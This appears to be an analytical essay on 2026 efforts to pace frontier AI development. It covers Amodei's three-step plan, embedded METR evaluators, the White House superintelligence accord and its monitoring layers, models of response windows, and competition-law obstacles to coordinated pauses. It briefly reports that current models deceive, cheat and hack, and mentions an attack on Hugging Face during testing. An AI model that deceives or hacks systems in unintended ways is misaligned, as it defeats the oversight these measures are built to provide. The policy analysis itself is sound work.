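1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products.
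2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei thinks proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to prevent dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, and he expects it to give the public more time to deliberate.

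Later in September, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers acknowledge that scarce hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could prevent such an explosion.

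They asked governments for three things. The first is better information, from auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. The second is the means to control an acceleration, such as limits on the rate of capability growth and the power to stop risky experiments. The third is emergency plans, according to the Greek site InfoCom's account of the paper. Olson (2026) reported their reason for urgency in his headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. If they are right, governments need these powers before the explosion begins. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, so the paper did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything.

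### Pledges, and an accord without a speed limit

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and said that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

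In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. President Trump, who had told the United Nations that he would not rein in superintelligence, also refused to slow the industry. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

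The one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" sets out four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

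The accord's first layer should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This layer also covers unreleased models, while it is less clear that the EU's AI Act does. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

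The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. If they meet these deadlines, the accord will go from signature to working controls in about four months, or one doubling. That is very fast for rules covering several companies, but each company writes its own standards, and some large developers did not sign. Microsoft's chief executive attended the September meeting but did not sign.

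Anthropic had already carried out much of Amodei's first step. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

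Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* includes his comment alongside more favourable ones. The redactions may limit the arrangement more than the headcount does, since they removed a lot of evidence from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but says that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised.

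| Amodei's step | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has pledged similar access |
| Coordination in democratic countries | Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord without limits on pace |
| Global coordination | The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel |

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved from proposing voluntary steps to proposing legislation. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider duty to pace the frontier. A month later, Congress had not passed any of these measures.

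### What a year or two would buy

The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm can serve as a rough response window. The figure is one person's guess about one kind of attack, so only the comparisons between windows matter. An extra year would lengthen the window to 18–24 months, and two extra years to 30–36.

How far an institution gets in that time depends on how long each stage takes. Suppose the 39-month cycle consists of 3 months of notice, 18 of deliberation, 3 of adoption, 12 of implementation and 3 of enforcement, and that the same stages take 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 months in the 8-month cycle. Both institutions start when the window opens.

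| Response window | 8-month cycle | 39-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, no slowdown | Still implementing | Has just begun to deliberate |
| 12 months, no slowdown | Finishes with 4 months to spare | Halfway through deliberation |
| 18 months (6 + 12) | Finishes with 10 months to spare | Still deliberating |
| 24 months (12 + 12) | Finishes with 16 months to spare | Has just adopted a rule |
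| 30 months (6 + 24) | Finishes with 22 months to spare | Halfway through implementation |
| 36 months (12 + 24) | Finishes with 28 months to spare | Ready to begin enforcement |

An institution with a three-week cycle finishes in every case. It could try eight measures one after another in six months, so it hardly needs the extra time. The institution with an 8-month cycle gains most if the window is short, because one extra year turns a failure into a success. The institution with a 39-month cycle never finishes, even with two extra years. It might pass a law and train inspectors, but the window would close before inspections began.

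It comes within three months of finishing, though, so a modest head start would be enough. Congress has one, since its members can draw on existing drafts and three state laws. A legislature as fast as California's was with SB 53 could just about pass a law in 12 months, and an extra year would let it correct its mistakes.

All this assumes that institutions start at once and keep going. Governments had 16 years between SARS and COVID-19, and most were still unprepared. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, and the technical standards may still be late. Alignment researchers can use extra time immediately because they already know what they want to study, but legislators may treat it as permission to wait, especially if slower progress also means fewer alarming incidents. An extra year is more useful to Congress if the slowdown comes with a deadline,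 or with an automatic rule like those that worked for hazardous waste.

Gaining this time would also require a larger slowdown than "an extra year or two" may suggest. At one doubling every four months, a 12-month window contains three doublings. To gain one year, developers would have to spread those doublings over 24 months, which is one every eight months, or half the present pace. That is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. To gain two years, they would have to slow to a third of the present pace. If the window is only six months, they would have to slow to a third of the present pace to gain one year, and to a fifth to gain two.

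### Agreeing to slow down before the window closes

Until developers agree to slow down, they use up the window at full speed. If the agreement then makes progress a fixed number of times slower, the gain is:

*time gained = (slowdown factor − 1) × (window − time taken to agree)*

In a 12-month window, an agreement to halve the pace of development (a slowdown factor of 2) gains developers 12 months if they reach it at once, more than 11 if it takes three weeks, four if it takes eight months, and none if it takes a year. A proposal to make up for slow institutions therefore depends on some institution acting quickly first, and a faster takeoff leaves less time for that too.

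Fear of rivals is one obstacle to slowing down. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet Fortune (2026) reported that week that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on more powerful models even as they paused some training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same conflict between what companies want collectively and what each can risk doing alone. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test whether a company would accept a serious loss.

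An agreement among the companies could overcome that fear, but it might be illegal. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less or to hold back better products, and a promise to improve models more slowly looks much like that. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, describes four ways to arrange a pause after a model fails a safety evaluation:

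- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails.
- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Competition law is the biggest problem for the second arrangement and could also affect the third. The fourth avoids this problem because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other, but it needs a legislature to act. The first is the quickest and does the least to reduce the fear of rivals. A government could help by giving companies legal permission to coordinate, which would take much less drafting than a complete set of safety rules.

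Even a lawful agreement would fail if each company suspected the others of cheating. Embedded evaluators could be most useful in easing that suspicion. METR has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other is keeping its promise without revealing how either trains its models. Evaluators would first need to agree on what counts as slowing down, because a company could train smaller models as promised while letting AI agents run far more of its research.

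AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option in which outside assessors would enforce a limit on risk itself, such as 1% existential risk per month, because measures like computing power track danger imperfectly. A company that used the full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 21% over two. A monthly limit therefore permits more total risk the longer the slowdown lasts, unless assessors tighten it. Nobody can yet measure such risks to within a percentage point, and the project accepts that this option needs more preparation than the others.

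The project also thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project blog that no existing law allows this and that passing one would take too long. The June order against Anthropic gives both views some support, because it was issued quickly but was legally doubtful. The order did not restrict training.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that would help with several of these problems. RAND recommends that the United States spend money now on ways to verify possible agreements, on regulatory expertise and on emergency plans, because nobody knows which policy the country will need. The employees' letter has a similar aim. Both reflect the view that the ability to slow down takes time to build, so a government that waits until it wants to slow down may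 be unable to.

### Patients, China and incumbents

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose that AI's benefits would last 50 years and that a catastrophe would end them all. A one-year delay loses a fiftieth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Counting deaths in the catastrophe itself would strengthen the case for delay. But the people harmed by the delay are those who are ill now, and they may not live long enough to benefit from the lower risk. Amodei replies that pacing would still allow fast progress and that existing models would stay in use.

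The argument about China is harder to answer. If only American companies slow down, they lose about a month of their lead over Chinese developers for each month of delay. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft and distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and doubts that China would push the frontier far ahead if it caught up. Chip controls could preserve part of the lead, but they could also make China less willing to take Amodei's third step. The American and Chinese governments have announced no draft agreement on pace.

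Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves from newcomers. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering when Amodei published his September essay, and a large company can pay for auditors more easily than a small one. saanyaojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That suggests he is sincere, though his proposal could still favour Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio, who have no AI company to protect, also want governments to be able to limit the pace.

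The details of a law are a better guide to whom it would favour than anyone's motives. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, while an expensive licence for every developer would keep them out. Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei moves some way from that bill in his November essay, where he says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from being sued.
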